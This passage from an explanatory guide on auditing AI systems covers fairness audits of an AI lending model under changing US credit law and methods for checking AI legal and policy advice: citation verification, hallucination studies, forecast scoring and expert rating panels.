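Black borrowers paid more than White borrowers, but not enough to cover their higher default rate. Women paid nearly the same as men although they defaulted less. The resulting gap in returns between loans to women and loans to men was 0.8 percentage points, or about $80 a year on every $10,000 outstanding. An auditor who looked only at prices would have missed the differences in default and concluded that Black borrowers got a worse deal than White borrowers and that the platform treated men and women almost identically.

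Coots and colleagues then looked for innocent explanations. The platform wanted higher returns on riskier loans, but its targets for Black borrowers and men were among the highest, so their loans should have earned slightly more than the others, not less. Men and Black borrowers might also have shopped around more and accepted only good offers. To test this, the researchers used 125,345 applications from 2021 to 2023 to estimate the returns if every approved applicant had accepted the loan they first asked for. The gaps remained. This is weaker evidence than the repayment records because many applicants never took these loans, so the returns had to be predicted from loans that others took.

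The remaining explanation was an error in the platform's estimates of risk. Repayment records and borrowers' estimated race and gender had been enough to reveal the disparity, but Coots and colleagues needed the platform's proprietary variables to trace its cause. They used these variables to build their own risk model, which, like the platform's, did not use race or gender. It was well calibrated for White, Asian and Hispanic borrowers and for men, but it underestimated the default rate for Black borrowers and slightly overestimated it for women. These errors disappeared when the researchers added race and gender to the model.

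A standard accuracy score would not have revealed the problem. The researchers measured how often each model ranked a randomly chosen defaulter as riskier than a randomly chosen borrower who repaid. The score was almost the same without race and gender (0.665) as with them (0.667).

Coots and colleagues had to build their own model because the lender withheld its risk score. Their model is a good stand-in, but it isn't the one used to price the loans. As a further check, they compared borrowers who had paid the same APR, assuming that the platform charged more when its estimate of risk was higher. Black borrowers defaulted more often than White borrowers at the same APR, and women less often than men. A regulator could repeat this comparison without any proprietary variables, since prices and defaults are usually available. But the comparison would not show whether the mistake lay in the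 risk score or in the step that turned the score into a price. Coots and colleagues conclude that miscalibration at least partly explains the gaps.

They also do not know why a model that is not given race would underestimate Black borrowers' risk. One suggestion is that the permitted variables may not capture whether a borrower has relatives who can help in an emergency. Three-year loans from 2019 also ran through the pandemic, so part of the miscalibration may reflect events that hit some groups harder and that no lender could have foreseen. However, errors in guessing race from names may have made the gaps look smaller than they were.

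Adding race and gender to the model would fix the calibration, but it would be illegal, and some applicants would be worse off. Coots and colleagues estimate that approval rates would fall by about 3 percentage points for Black applicants and rise by about 1.5 points for women, and that average APRs for Black borrowers would rise by 0.8 points. An audit can produce these figures, but deciding whether it is fairer to ignore race or to charge equally risky people the same price is a value judgment.

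### Applicants who never got a loan

A lender could turn away minority applicants at random, offer fair terms to the rest and still pass the profit test. Coots and colleagues give this example and limit their conclusions to pricing. This is the problem of selective labels again, since refused applicants produce no repayment record. In their data, most approved applicants produced none either, because only 14.7 per cent of those approved between 2021 and 2023 accepted the offer.

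If different people at the bank make the decisions, an auditor can learn something from the fact that some are more lenient than others. Suppose two loan officers each receive 1,000 applications, and the bank hands these out in order of arrival, so that neither officer gets the easier cases. This invented example shows what they did:

| | Approved | Defaulted |
|---|---|---|
| Lenient officer | 800 | 56 |
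| Strict officer | 600 | 36 |

The contraction method of Lakkaraju and colleagues uses the lenient officer's records to test an AI system. The auditor takes the 800 approved borrowers, whose outcomes are all known, and has the system rank them by risk. Dropping the 200 it ranks as riskiest leaves 600 loans, as many as the strict officer made. If 28 of those 600 borrowers defaulted, the system did better than the strict officer, who had 36 defaults from a comparable set of applicants.

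The auditor still doesn't know whether the 200 people the lenient officer refused would have repaid. If the AI system would have approved some of them, the test leaves those loans out. The auditor also can't use the test to judge a system that would approve 90 per cent of applicants, because no officer was that lenient.

The same records can help with infra-marginality. The lenient officer made 200 more loans than the strict one and had 20 more defaults. If the lenient officer would approve everyone the strict one would, the borrowers only the lenient officer would approve default at a rate of 10 per cent. These borrowers are near the limit for approval, so an auditor can compare their default rates across groups. If the rate were 10 per cent among men but only 5 per cent among women, the strict officer would be turning away safer women than men.

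All of this depends on the bank having assigned applications without regard to risk. If it had sent difficult cases to the stricter officer, the comparison would be confounded in the same way as one between AI and doctors' prescriptions. Assignment by order of arrival is called quasi-random because it involves no actual randomization, so the auditor should check that the two sets of applicants are similar.

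A fully automated lender may have no officers to compare, but it can approve a random sample of the applicants its system would refuse. In the earlier example, a bank refused 400 of 1,000 applicants, so the default rate among all 1,000 could be anywhere from 3 to 43 per cent. If the bank lends to 50 of those 400, chosen at random, and 10 default, the default rate among the 400 is probably between 10 and 34 per cent. That puts the rate for all 1,000 between about 7 and 16.5 per cent.

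That is a large gain from 50 loans, but the bank could lose the value of up to ten loans, less whatever it recovers and earns in interest. It may also leave ten people with debts they could not afford. A lender can reduce the harm by sampling more applicants just over the limit and fewer of the riskiest, then weighting the results to correct for the uneven sampling. If it excludes the riskiest, it will learn nothing about them.

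### The change in US law

In the United States, much of the demand for such audits came from the Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974. The Act bans lenders from disparate treatment, which means deliberately treating people differently because of characteristics such as race or sex. For almost fifty years, the regulation that implements it, Regulation B, also recognised disparate impact. A lender could break the law without meaning to if a neutral-looking practice hit one group harder and either did not meet a legitimate business need or met one that a less harmful practice would have met just as well. This doctrine could cover software that unintentionally charges women too much for their risk.

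The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which administers the Act, removed disparate impact from the regulation in a rule that took effect on 21 July 2026. In *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), the agency argues that the Act's text covers a lender's reasons for acting and contains no language about effects. It adds that fear of liability may push lenders to balance their decisions by race and may burden developers of AI models. The Supreme Court has never decided whether the Act covers disparate impact.

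The new rule still forbids lenders to use a neutral criterion as a deliberate proxy for race or another protected characteristic. This changes the evidence an audit needs. Repayment data can show that a system overcharges women, but not that somebody designed it to do so. For that, an auditor would look to development records, such as the reasons a team gave for choosing a variable. (The European Union's rules on credit scoring put more weight on such records anyway.)

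Lenders may still audit themselves, but they have lost one legal reason to. Some asked the CFPB to confirm that they could keep estimating applicants' race to check their own compliance, and the CFPB declined, saying the necessary guidance would be too detailed for a regulation. Commercial interest will not fully replace the legal pressure. The platform that Coots and colleagues studied was losing money by underestimating Black borrowers' risk, so it had a reason to look for that error, but it had less reason to look for the error that made women's loans more profitable.

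Other laws still cover disparate impact. *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B* (2026), a guide for consumer lawyers from the National Consumer Law Center, explains that the Fair Housing Act still allows such claims over mortgages and other home-related loans. The Supreme Court confirmed this in 2015. For personal loans, borrowers may have to rely on state law, and the guide lists California, Illinois, Massachusetts, New Jersey and New York as states with strong statutes. In the Massachusetts Attorney General's *Multistate Guidance on Antidiscrimination Protections*, the attorneys general of 14 states maintain that these state protections remain enforceable, including for loans. Place's *As feds retreat, California boosts fair-lending enforcement* (2026) reports that California's legislators have also passed a bill to increase enforcement. A nationwide lender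 therefore still has good reason to measure the effects of its software.

Two federal lawsuits challenge the rule. The National Fair Housing Alliance sued in Washington, D.C., in May, with co-plaintiffs including BLDS, which sells statistical analysis to lenders, and the software developer SolasAI (Consumer Finance Monitor, *Advocacy Groups and Private Companies File Lawsuit Against Revised ECOA Rule*, 2026). The National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers sued in Massachusetts in October, according to their counsel, the National Consumer Law Center (Rouzer, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*, 2026).

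The Washington plaintiffs did not ask the judge to suspend the rule while the case proceeds, so it remains in force. Consumer Finance Monitor (2026) reports that written arguments will continue until 12 January 2027 and expects the losing side to appeal.

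## Law and policy: finding the parts of the advice that can be checked

Legal and policy advice has outcomes too, such as a court's ruling or the change in rents after a council caps them. These are harder to use than repayment records because they seldom show whether the advice was good. An auditor usually learns more by splitting a memo or brief into separate claims. Some claims can be checked against an existing record, such as the text of a cited case, and some can be checked later against an outcome, such as next year's count of building permits.

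### Court rulings as an answer key

A company can lose in court even when the memo it relied on was good. Suppose the company in the earlier example hires the engineer on its memo's advice that a court probably wouldn't enforce the old contract. The former employer sues, and it turns out that the engineer took a customer list. The company loses, although the memo was sound on the facts the AI system had been given, which didn't include the list.

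Bad luck of this kind might even out over hundreds of memos, but the disputes that reach a ruling aren't a random sample, as Priest and Klein (1984) argued in *The Selection of Disputes for Litigation*. In their model, the law sets a standard, such as the least care a driver must take, and every case falls some distance above or below it. Both parties estimate that distance, with some error.

Suppose the plaintiff thinks the case lies exactly on the line and puts the chance of winning at 50 per cent. A defendant whose estimate is one standard deviation less favourable to the plaintiff puts it at 16 per cent. Now move both estimates two standard deviations in the defendant's favour. The parties disagree about the facts as much as before, but they now put the plaintiff's chance at 2.2 per cent and 0.1 per cent. In the model, they go to trial if

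P_p − P_d > (C − S)/J,

where P_p and P_d are the plaintiff's and the defendant's estimates of the plaintiff's chance, C is the combined cost of a trial, S is the combined cost of settling and J is the sum at stake. If $100,000 is at stake and a trial costs the two sides $20,000 more than a settlement, their estimates must differ by more than 20 percentage points. The close case has a gap of 34 points and goes to trial. The clear case has a gap of 2 points and settles.

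Klerman and Lee's *The Selection of Disputes at Forty* concludes that forty years of research support the claim that tried cases are unrepresentative. The research gives much less support to the original article's most famous prediction, that plaintiffs tend to win about half of all trials. In one study they describe, experts read the files on medical malpractice claims, including those that settled. Only 10 per cent of the claims that involved a medical error went to trial, compared with 23 per cent of those that did not.

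The bias can also go in the opposite direction. For a time in the thirteenth century, judges had juries give verdicts even in private prosecutions that the parties had already settled. Juries found 37 per cent of those defendants guilty, compared with 82 per cent in the cases that had not settled. A study of contingent-fee cases in New York City found almost no bias. Because the bias varies this much, an auditor has no standard correction to apply.

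An invented example shows how large the effect could be. An AI system predicts the right winner in 95 per cent of clear disputes and 60 per cent of close ones. If courts ruled on 900 clear disputes and 100 close ones, the system would be right in about 91.5 per cent of them. If only 18 of the clear disputes and 40 of the close ones went to trial, it would be right in about 71 per cent of the rulings. An auditor could use those 58 rulings to compare two systems on the same cases, but neither score would reliably measure accuracy on the disputes that settle, as about two thirds do in the United States.

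### Rulings that nobody appealed

Most rulings are never reviewed by a higher court, so a ruling may stand only because no one appealed it. *Plaintiphobia in State Courts Redux?* (Eisenberg and Heise, 2015) studied 8,872 civil trials in US state courts and found 646 concluded appeals. Appeals courts reversed 40.9 per cent of the judgments that defendants appealed and 21 per cent of those that plaintiffs appealed. An auditor who counted every unreversed judgment as correct would include more than 8,000 that no appeals court had ruled on.

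Reversal rates also depend on who picks the cases. Federal appeals courts must take the appeals that losing parties bring. U.S. Courts figures show that they reversed 7.9 per cent of those they decided on the merits in the year to September 2025. The Supreme Court chooses what to hear, and in its 2024 term it heard arguments in 73 cases out of 3,856 filed. It has reversed the lower court in 71.4 per cent of its cases since 2007, according to Ballotpedia's *SCOTUS case reversal rates*. Because the Court selects its cases, that figure does not show how often lower courts get the law wrong.

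Some reversals are not caused by legal error. In the District of Columbia, the appeals court reversed 153 of the 176 criminal cases it decided that year. Those reversals made up 29 per cent of all criminal reversals in the federal appeals courts, probably because President Trump had pardoned people who were appealing convictions over the 2021 attack on the Capitol. A memo that had predicted those convictions would stand may have been right about the law.

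Most decisions also go unpublished. The Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Court of Appeals* (2026) counts 3,420 published opinions among the 24,318 decisions that the regional appeals courts issued on the merits in the 2025 fiscal year, or about one in seven. Kastellec and Lax, in *Case Selection and the Study of Judicial Politics*, warn that studying only published cases can give a misleading picture of what a court does. An answer key that an auditor builds only from published cases can be misleading in the same way.

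### The same city without the rent cap

The effect of a rent cap is the difference between the city with the cap and the same city without it, and nobody can observe the second. Suppose builders got permits for 1,000 flats in the year before the cap and 800 in the year after. A brief that had blamed the cap in advance for a loss of 200 flats would look exactly right. But interest rates rose that year, and in similar cities without a cap, permits fell from 1,000 to 850. The usual estimate of the cap's effect subtracts their change from the city's own:

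(800 − 1,000) − (850 − 1,000) = −50.

This method, called difference-in-differences, assumes that without the cap, permits in the city would have changed as they did in the other cities, and that the cap didn't affect those cities. If builders responded to the cap by moving 30 flats across the city boundary, the other cities would have had 820 permits without it, and the cap's true effect was a loss of only 20 flats. An auditor who wants to check the brief against permits therefore has to defend a comparison first. Even then, the estimate covers only the cap's effect, so it can't settle whether the council would have done better with housing vouchers.

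### Whether a hard case has a right answer

In some cases the auditor may be looking for an answer that doesn't exist. Legal philosophers have argued for decades about whether there are such cases, most famously H. L. A. Hart and Ronald Dworkin.

In *The Concept of Law* (1961), Hart argued that general words have an "open texture", so any rule will leave some cases unsettled. His example was a rule that bans vehicles from a park, which clearly covers a car but may or may not cover a bicycle or a toy car. In unsettled cases, he argued, the judge has discretion and makes new law by choosing.

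Dworkin replied that judges remain bound even when no rule settles a case, because the law also contains principles. In *Riggs v. Palmer*, an 1889 case that Dworkin often used, a young man had murdered his grandfather to inherit under the grandfather's will. New York's statute on wills made no exception for murderers, but the court refused him the inheritance on the principle that nobody should profit from their own wrong. Dworkin held that even hard cases nearly always have a right answer, which follows from the best overall justification of the existing law. He described how an imaginary judge called Hercules, who has unlimited skill and time, would find it.

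Two judges dissented in *Riggs*, which a defender of Hart can cite as evidence that the principle left the court a choice. A defender of Dworkin can reply that the judges on both sides argued as if the question had a right answer. Neither point settles the matter, because people can disagree sincerely and argue earnestly about a question whether or not it has a right answer.

The two views have different consequences for an audit. Suppose two good lawyers disagree about whether the engineer's contract is enforceable. If Dworkin is right, one of them has probably made a mistake, but the auditor has no ideal judge like Hercules to determine which. If Hart is right and the case falls in the unsettled area, neither lawyer is necessarily mistaken. A memo that says the law requires one outcome would then be wrong however the judge rules, because the client isn't told that the judge has a choice.

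An auditor can do some of the work without settling this. The Congressional Research Service lists 97 disagreements between federal appeals courts that arose or deepened in 2025 and were still unresolved in July 2026. Seven concern labour and employment. Lawyers may dispute which court reads a statute better, or there may be no answer. But each court's decision binds the trial courts in its own region, so an auditor can look up which rule governs a client in Ohio. The auditor can also easily check whether the memo told the client that other courts disagree.

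### Splitting the advice into claims

The legal memo includes the sentence "The state's highest court refused to enforce a similar two-year ban in 2019, so a court would probably refuse here too." It contains at least six claims: there was such a case, the highest court decided it in 2019, the ban lasted two years, the court refused to enforce it, the engineer's contract is similar in the ways that matter, and a court will probably treat it the same way. It also implies a seventh, that nothing since 2019 has changed the rule. An auditor who only marked the whole sentence right or wrong would have to guess at the prediction and might not look up the rest.

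The table sorts the main claims in the memo and the rent brief by what could settle them.

| Claim | What could settle it | When |
|---|---|---|
| **Legal memo** | | |
| The cited case exists | A court database | Now |
| It says what the memo claims | The text of the ruling | Now |
| It is still good law | Later rulings and statutes | Now |
| The rule fits these facts | The contract's wording settles part of it; the rest is judgement | Partly now |
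| The company will win | A ruling | Later, if nobody settles |
| The company should win | No record or outcome in a hard case | Never |
| **Policy brief** | | |
| Rents rose 8 per cent last year | Official statistics | Now |
| Rent caps reduce the supply of rental flats | Studies of other cities, which may disagree | Partly now |
| Permits will fall next year | The permit count | Later, if the council adopts the cap |
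| Tenants' security matters more than new flats | No record or outcome | Never |

The memo's claims that the company will win and that it should win are easy to confuse. The claim that it will win is a forecast, so an auditor can score it whichever philosopher is right. A client often cares most about that forecast, but a judge reading the same memo would want to know who should win.

Researchers tend to choose the parts that are easiest to score. *A rapid evidence review of evaluation techniques for large language models* (Kelsall, Tan and colleagues, 2025) covers 140 papers on language models in law. Of the 24 that dealt with predicting judgments, 23 had the model pick from fixed labels, such as guilty or not guilty, and only six included any legal reasoning. An auditor can avoid this by listing all the claims first, then marking those that can't be scored as unchecked rather than dropping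 them.

It also helps to check whether anyone could follow the advice before asking whether it is wise. Barbieri, Vargas and Ferraz (2026), in *Auditing AI Investment Recommendations as Executable Actions*, did this with recommendations to buy shares. In one scenario, an investor has $900 and the broker charges $2.50 per $1,000, or part of $1,000, on each order. Advice to place two $450 orders doubles the fee without any benefit. One of the simulated advisers they built for the study had the highest agreement with a reference portfolio, at 0.94, but broke a rule of this kind in 42 per cent of its runs.

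Barbieri and colleagues also tested GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 on scenarios designed to be difficult. GPT-5.5's advice was valid in 60 per cent of runs and Claude Opus 4.8's in 53 per cent. When software calculated the fees for the models, the figures rose to 100 and 99 per cent. The rent brief contains similar calculations. If it proposes eight inspectors on a budget that pays for five, the auditor can report the shortfall without taking a view on rent control.

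### Checking the citations

Invented cases are the best-known failure of AI legal advice, and the easiest to detect. In 2023 a judge in Manhattan sanctioned two lawyers in *Mata v. Avianca* for filing a brief that cited cases ChatGPT had made up. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) reports that courts worldwide have since issued more than 2,000 decisions involving material that AI fabricated, according to a database kept by the researcher Damien Charlotin. Most involve people representing themselves, but more than 800 involve licensed lawyers.

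Those decisions show that the problem is common, but they don't give an error rate. Nobody knows how many filings used AI, and the database can only include fabrications that somebody noticed and a court wrote about. To get a rate, an auditor has to check every citation in a sample of the system's memos.

The auditor can first check whether the citations exist, which takes seconds with a free tool run by the Free Law Project, a non-profit. The tool matches citations against more than 18 million in its database. A citation it can't find may be fake or may just be missing from the database, so the auditor should search elsewhere before calling it invented.

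Next, the auditor has to read the case, find the passage that supports the memo's claim, and note whose view it expresses. A court's opinion describes the losing side's arguments as well as the court's own reasoning, so a careless reader can attribute to the court a claim it rejected.

Finally, the auditor checks the case in a citator, a service that tracks whether later decisions have overruled or weakened it. Checking only the cited case can miss an error. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2025) describes, for example, an answer about abortion law that cited *Planned Parenthood v. Reynolds*, a real case that no court had overturned. But the answer relied on that case's account of *Planned Parenthood v. Casey*, which the Supreme Court had overruled in 2022.

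### How often legal research tools get it wrong

Magesh and colleagues ran the first preregistered test of commercial AI tools for legal research. They wrote or collected 202 questions and registered them publicly before running them, so they couldn't later pick only those that made the tools look bad. Between March and May 2024, they tested two tools from Thomson Reuters and one from LexisNexis. Some questions contained a false premise, such as a request for a case showing that a pedestrian can commit theft by absorbing sunlight meant for solar panels.

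They scored each answer's accuracy and its citations separately. An answer was incorrect if it contained any false information, and a correct answer was "misgrounded" if it cited a source that didn't support it. They counted both as hallucinations, because a lawyer who cites the wrong case for a true statement will still be in trouble in court. They counted refusals and answers without sources as incomplete.

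By this definition, LexisNexis's Lexis+ AI and Thomson Reuters's Ask Practical Law AI each hallucinated in just over one answer in six, and Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research in one in three. Ask Practical Law AI was less reliable than Lexis+ AI, however, because 62 per cent of its answers were incomplete, compared with 18 per cent for Lexis+ AI. Among the complete answers, about half of Ask Practical Law AI's were hallucinated, compared with about a fifth of Lexis+ AI's.

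Westlaw's answers were also longer than Lexis's, averaging 350 words against 219, so they contained more claims that could be false. If each claim has a 3 per cent chance of being wrong, an answer with five claims has a 14 per cent chance of containing an error, and an answer with ten has a 26 per cent chance. An auditor should therefore report errors per claim as well as errors per answer. The auditor should also report how serious the errors are, because one false claim about a deadline can do more damage than five wrong dates in a footnote.

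To test whether their scores depended on the rater, Magesh and colleagues had another person score a random sample of 48 answers using only the written instructions. The two sets of scores matched on 85.4 per cent of the answers (kappa 0.77). That is high agreement for legal work, and it suggests that different people can apply these definitions in much the same way, though they would find it harder to agree this closely on whether the advice was wise.

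The tools in that study are now more than two years old. Vals AI's *VLAIR* (2025) tested ChatGPT and three specialised products in July 2025 on 200 research questions from US law firms, and dropped one question after finding a mistake in its wording. Lawyers and law librarians scored the answers without knowing who or what had written them. ChatGPT scored 80 per cent for accuracy and the specialised products between 78 and 81. The specialised products scored 6 points higher than ChatGPT on average for the quality of their sources. Lawyers who answered the same questions without AI scored lower on every criterion, with 69 per cent overall against 74 to 78 per cent for the AI products.

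The studies used different questions and products, and Vals AI gave partial marks, so the results don't show that the error rate fell from a third to a fifth. An accuracy score of 80 per cent may mean that a fifth of the answers were wrong, or that most answers left something out. The published results didn't include the tools from LexisNexis and Westlaw, and any company could withdraw its product before publication, which is another form of selection.

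The comparison with lawyers also needs care. The law firms that contributed the questions also supplied model answers, and the lawyers lost marks when a short reply left out a point in those answers, though some clients would have preferred the short reply. Magesh and colleagues had instead counted an answer as correct even if it covered only part of the question. An auditor has to decide in advance how to treat omissions, because the choice can change the ranking.

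A later Vals AI test shows why an average score can mislead. EconoTimes' *AI Legal Benchmark Finds Local Referrals Lag Behind Legal Explanations* (2026) reports how 23 models gave first advice on civil legal problems in 252 simulated conversations covering the law of six states. The models met 78 to 87 per cent of the criteria for explaining the law, but only 30 to 50 per cent of those for directing the person to a particular service, such as a local legal-aid group. The best model scored 76 per cent overall, below Vals AI's 80 per cent threshold for a dependable first contact.

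Somebody facing eviction may need an office's address more than the explanation, and it is easy to check whether the office exists, serves that county and takes eviction cases. In this test, experts wrote the criteria and an AI grader applied them. An auditor could check the referrals more directly by phoning the offices.

### Sources in policy briefs

Policy documents can also contain invented references. In July 2025 the Australian government published a report by the consultancy Deloitte on a computer system that helps to penalise welfare recipients. Christopher Rudge, a researcher at the University of Sydney, noticed that the report cited academic works that didn't exist. It also contained an invented quotation from a court judgment. Deloitte agreed to repay part of its roughly A$440,000 fee, and disclosed in a corrected version that its staff had used a language model.

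The government department said that the recommendations stayed the same after the corrections. Perhaps other evidence in the review was enough to support them, or perhaps nobody had based them on the references. Checking the citations can't show which is true, so the auditor would have to find out what evidence each recommendation rests on.

To check a causal claim, the auditor should look at what the cited study measured. Diamond, McQuade and Qian (2019) found that when San Francisco extended rent control to more buildings, affected landlords cut the rental housing they supplied by 15 per cent. If the council's brief cites this study for the claim that rent control cuts a city's housing by 15 per cent, it misstates the finding, because the figure covers only the affected landlords' buildings and some of the flats they stopped renting out were sold to owner-occupiers. Whether the result applies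 to a different city that exempts new buildings is a matter of judgement, as is whether a legal rule fits new facts.

Comparing a brief with one that a human expert wrote is a weaker check. For *Report-based Recommendations for Policy Making and Agency Operations*, Edwards, Edwards and colleagues (2026) collected 493 recommendations from British and American reports on care homes and children's services, and had language models write their own from the same evidence. Experts then rated whether each new recommendation suited the evidence and, separately, whether it matched the human one. Separating the two ratings is sensible because a recommendation can follow from the evidence without resembling what the inspectors wrote, but neither rating measured whether anyone's care improved.

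### Scoring the forecasts

Advice often contains forecasts in a form that nobody can score, such as "construction may slow". An auditor can ask the system to restate them as events with a date and a probability, and this needs no access beyond the ability to ask questions. Suppose the council adopts the cap, and a year later the auditor looks up what happened to four such forecasts:

| Forecast for the first year | Probability | Happened? | Squared error |
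|---|---|---|---|
| Permits fall by at least 5 per cent | 60% | Yes | 0.16 |
| Rents in exempt buildings rise | 70% | Yes | 0.09 |
| At least 50 landlords apply for an exemption | 80% | No | 0.64 |
| Fewer tenants move house | 90% | Yes | 0.01 |

The last column is (p − o)², where p is the probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. The average of these values is the Brier score. Here it is 0.225, and most of that comes from one confident mistake. A perfect forecaster would score 0, and one who always said 50 per cent would score 0.25, so the brief did only slightly better than that.

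Forecasters get the best expected Brier score by stating what they believe. Lower scores are better, and somebody who thinks an event has a 70 per cent chance can expect a score of 0.21 by saying so, 0.25 by saying 50 per cent, and 0.30 by saying 100 per cent.

The score needs a benchmark, though. At the reversal rates given earlier, a program that put the chance of reversal at 8 per cent for every federal appeal would score about 0.07 without reading any cases. At the Supreme Court, a constant forecast of 71 per cent would score about 0.20. A legal AI system that scored 0.10 would therefore do worse than the benchmark in the federal appeals courts but much better than it at the Supreme Court.

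The auditor also needs many forecasts. If a system assigns a 70 per cent probability to events that happen 60 per cent of the time, an auditor with a hundred independent cases would detect the difference only about half the time. Forecasts in a policy brief are rarely independent, because a single event, such as a jump in interest rates, can make several of them wrong at once. Who chooses the questions also matters, because a system that forecasts only near-certainties will get a good score without giving the council any useful information.

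To avoid waiting for new rulings, an auditor can test the system on court cases that have already been decided. These should be cases decided after the model's training data ended, because the model may have seen earlier rulings during training. *Promises and pitfalls of artificial intelligence for legal applications* gives a similar example from programming, where GPT-4 solved most of the contest problems published before its training data ended but failed on later ones. The auditor should also stop the system from searching the web for the result. A separate test, which needs no outcomes, is to check whether the system's probabilities are consistent with one another.

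### Early indicators of later results

When effects take a decade to appear, the auditor can try to predict them from earlier results. The economists Susan Athey, Raj Chetty, Guido Imbens and Hyunseung Kang developed a method for this, the surrogate index, which combines several early indicators into one estimate of the later outcome.

Suppose the council wants to know how the cap will affect the number of rental flats in ten years. The auditor starts with older records from other cities that cover both the early years and the tenth. In this invented example, a 10 per cent fall in permits over the first two years goes with 2 per cent fewer rental flats after ten years, and each 1 per cent of rental flats that landlords sell off goes with a further 1 per cent drop. The auditor then compares the city with similar ones two years after the cap and finds that permits are 15 per cent lower and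 that landlords have sold an extra 1.5 per cent of their flats. The index therefore predicts 3 + 1.5 = 4.5 per cent fewer rental flats after ten years.

This assumes the cap affects later supply only through permits and sales. If landlords also stop repairing roofs and some flats become uninhabitable in the eighth year, the index won't reflect the loss. The same assumption failed in the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, where heart drugs killed patients in a way that the count of extra heartbeats didn't capture.

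The older records must also still apply. If they come from a time when interest rates were low, a fall in permits may have meant something different. Measuring the early effects requires a sound comparison too, which raises all the difficulties of the permit example above.

Athey and colleagues tested the index on a job-training experiment in California with nine years of results. Employment in the first year and a half would have been enough to estimate the programme's effect on average employment over all nine years. That is encouraging, but the test only covered job training. Before relying on an index for rent caps, an auditor would want to test it on cities that introduced caps more than ten years ago.

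### Advice that passes every check

Listing and checking the claims in the company's memo won't reveal what the memo left out. Every case it cites may exist, say what the memo claims and still be good law, but the memo may have omitted the ruling that the other side will rely on. Hicks cites research on AI-written briefs in which even the strongest models sometimes conceded points their client didn't need to give up, or dropped strong arguments from earlier filings.

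Court records can help a little here. In *Facts & Fictions*, Zhang, Nadeem and colleagues had AI systems predict the questions that Supreme Court justices would ask, then compared them with transcripts of the real hearings. Most models touched on more than 60 per cent of the legal issues the justices raised, but when the researchers looked for the details of those issues, the best model covered at most 41 per cent. An auditor could similarly list the issues a court discussed in its later ruling and check whether the memo had raised them. This works even if the company lost because of the customer list. The check is unfair only where an issue depended on facts that nobody had disclosed.

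The brief could also pass, with accurate rents, correctly reported studies and well-calibrated forecasts, but that wouldn't settle how to weigh tenants' security against new flats.

A high share of correct claims also doesn't mean that the conclusion is probably right. If a memo makes 40 claims and the auditor confirms 38, the other two may be that the engineer's contract resembles the one in the 2019 case and that the company can therefore make the hire. The company's decision depends on those two claims, and the auditor needs people who can judge legal reasoning to assess them.

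## Running an expert panel when several answers are defensible

Good lawyers may disagree about whether the engineer's contract resembles the one in the 2019 case. If an auditor asks nine lawyers whether the memo is right, each will compare it with the memo they would have written. It is better to ask whether the memo is defensible, because a lawyer can say yes and still prefer a different answer.

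German law makes examiners distinguish between whether an answer is defensible and how persuasive it is. In *SoK*, a review of how people and machines grade legal answers, Nagl (2026) explains that an examiner may not mark a solution wrong if it is defensible and the candidate argues for it consistently. The examiner may still give it fewer points than a better-argued one. If a candidate sues, the court fully reviews whether the examiner marked a defensible answer wrong, but mostly leaves judgements of persuasiveness to the examiner.

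### Choosing the raters

The raters need to know the area of law and the jurisdiction, and they should differ in the ways that competent people in the field differ. Lawyers who act for employers may read the engineer's contract differently from lawyers who act for employees, so a panel drawn only from the first group would show only what employers' lawyers find defensible. Recruiting from both sides will probably lower the agreement figures, but that is acceptable because the auditor is trying to find the range of defensible answers.

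None of the raters should work for the developer, as the reviewing doctors in Utah did. The auditor should publish how the raters were recruited and how many people declined.

Economists can judge whether the rent brief's forecast for new building is defensible, but their training gives them no special authority on whether tenants' security matters more than new flats. An auditor could put that second question to tenants, landlords and people looking for a home, and should report their answers separately from the economists'.

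### What the raters should see

Graders respond to things unrelated to an answer's quality. Nagl cites research showing that marks in the German state law exams vary with the candidate's gender and the origin of their name, and that graders drift towards a mark they have already seen. The auditor should therefore hide from raters who or what wrote each answer and what the other raters thought. Raters also shouldn't know how the court ruled, because a memo's flaws look more obvious to somebody who knows the client lost.

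Length and style are harder to hide from raters. For *The Nature of Essay Grades in Law School* (Klein and Hart, 1968), law professors graded the same 80 answers to a contracts question. Their average grades correlated 0.56 with answer length and 0.25 with handwriting quality. Some of the correlation with length may be deserved, since a longer answer can cover more. In a follow-up, *The Nature and Correlates of Law School Essay Grades* (Linn, Klein and Hart, 1970), high grades went to students who concentrated on the major issues and argued both sides, but also to those who used legal jargon. An auditor can at least put every answer into the same format, and can check afterwards whether the blinding worked by asking the raters which answers they thought came from an AI system.

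Mixing in answers by human lawyers gives the auditor a benchmark. If the panel rejects 12 per cent of the AI system's memos, that rate is comparable to the lawyers' if it also rejects 15 per cent of their memos, but much worse if it rejects only 2 per cent of them. For a fair comparison, the lawyers must have had the same facts and a realistic amount of time.

The auditor can slip in two other kinds of memo. One is a memo the rater has already scored, which shows whether the rater scores consistently. The other contains a planted mistake, such as a 30-day deadline where the statute sets 20. If most of the panel misses the mistake, their approval of the other memos is weaker evidence that those memos are sound. Exam boards similarly hide scripts with known scores in a grader's pile to catch anyone who has become harsher or more lenient.

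### Rating alone and conferring

Raters who talk to each other can correct mistakes. For example, one of them may know that the legislature changed the rule last year. But they may also defer to whoever is most senior or most confident.

The Delphi method, which researchers at the RAND Corporation developed during the Cold War, is designed to let raters learn from each other's reasoning without deferring to each other. Raters stay anonymous to one another. They score alone, read a summary of the group's scores and reasons, and score again, usually for two or more rounds.

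The RAND/UCLA appropriateness method, developed in the 1980s to decide which patients should have a medical procedure, lets the raters meet. A panel, usually of nine doctors, reads a summary of the evidence, and each doctor privately rates every case from 1 to 9. They then discuss the cases where they differed and rate everything again, still privately. A case counts as appropriate if the median rating is at least 7 and the panel does not disagree. In a panel of nine, disagreement means at least three ratings from 1 to 3 and at least three from 7 to 9.

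Suppose nine lawyers use this scale to rate how defensible a memo is and give it 2, 2, 3, 7, 7, 8, 8, 8 and 9. The average is 6, which looks like mild approval, although nobody gave it a 6. The median is 7, which looks better. Under the RAND/UCLA rule, the memo counts as uncertain because three lawyers thought it clearly bad. The method suits contested questions because nobody has to change their rating to reach agreement.

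Whichever method the auditor picks, they should keep the ratings from before the discussion and ask anyone who changes a rating to say why. "I had missed the 2024 amendment" is a good reason. If the ratings converge and nobody can give a good reason, the auditor should trust the earlier ratings more than the later ones.

### Measuring agreement

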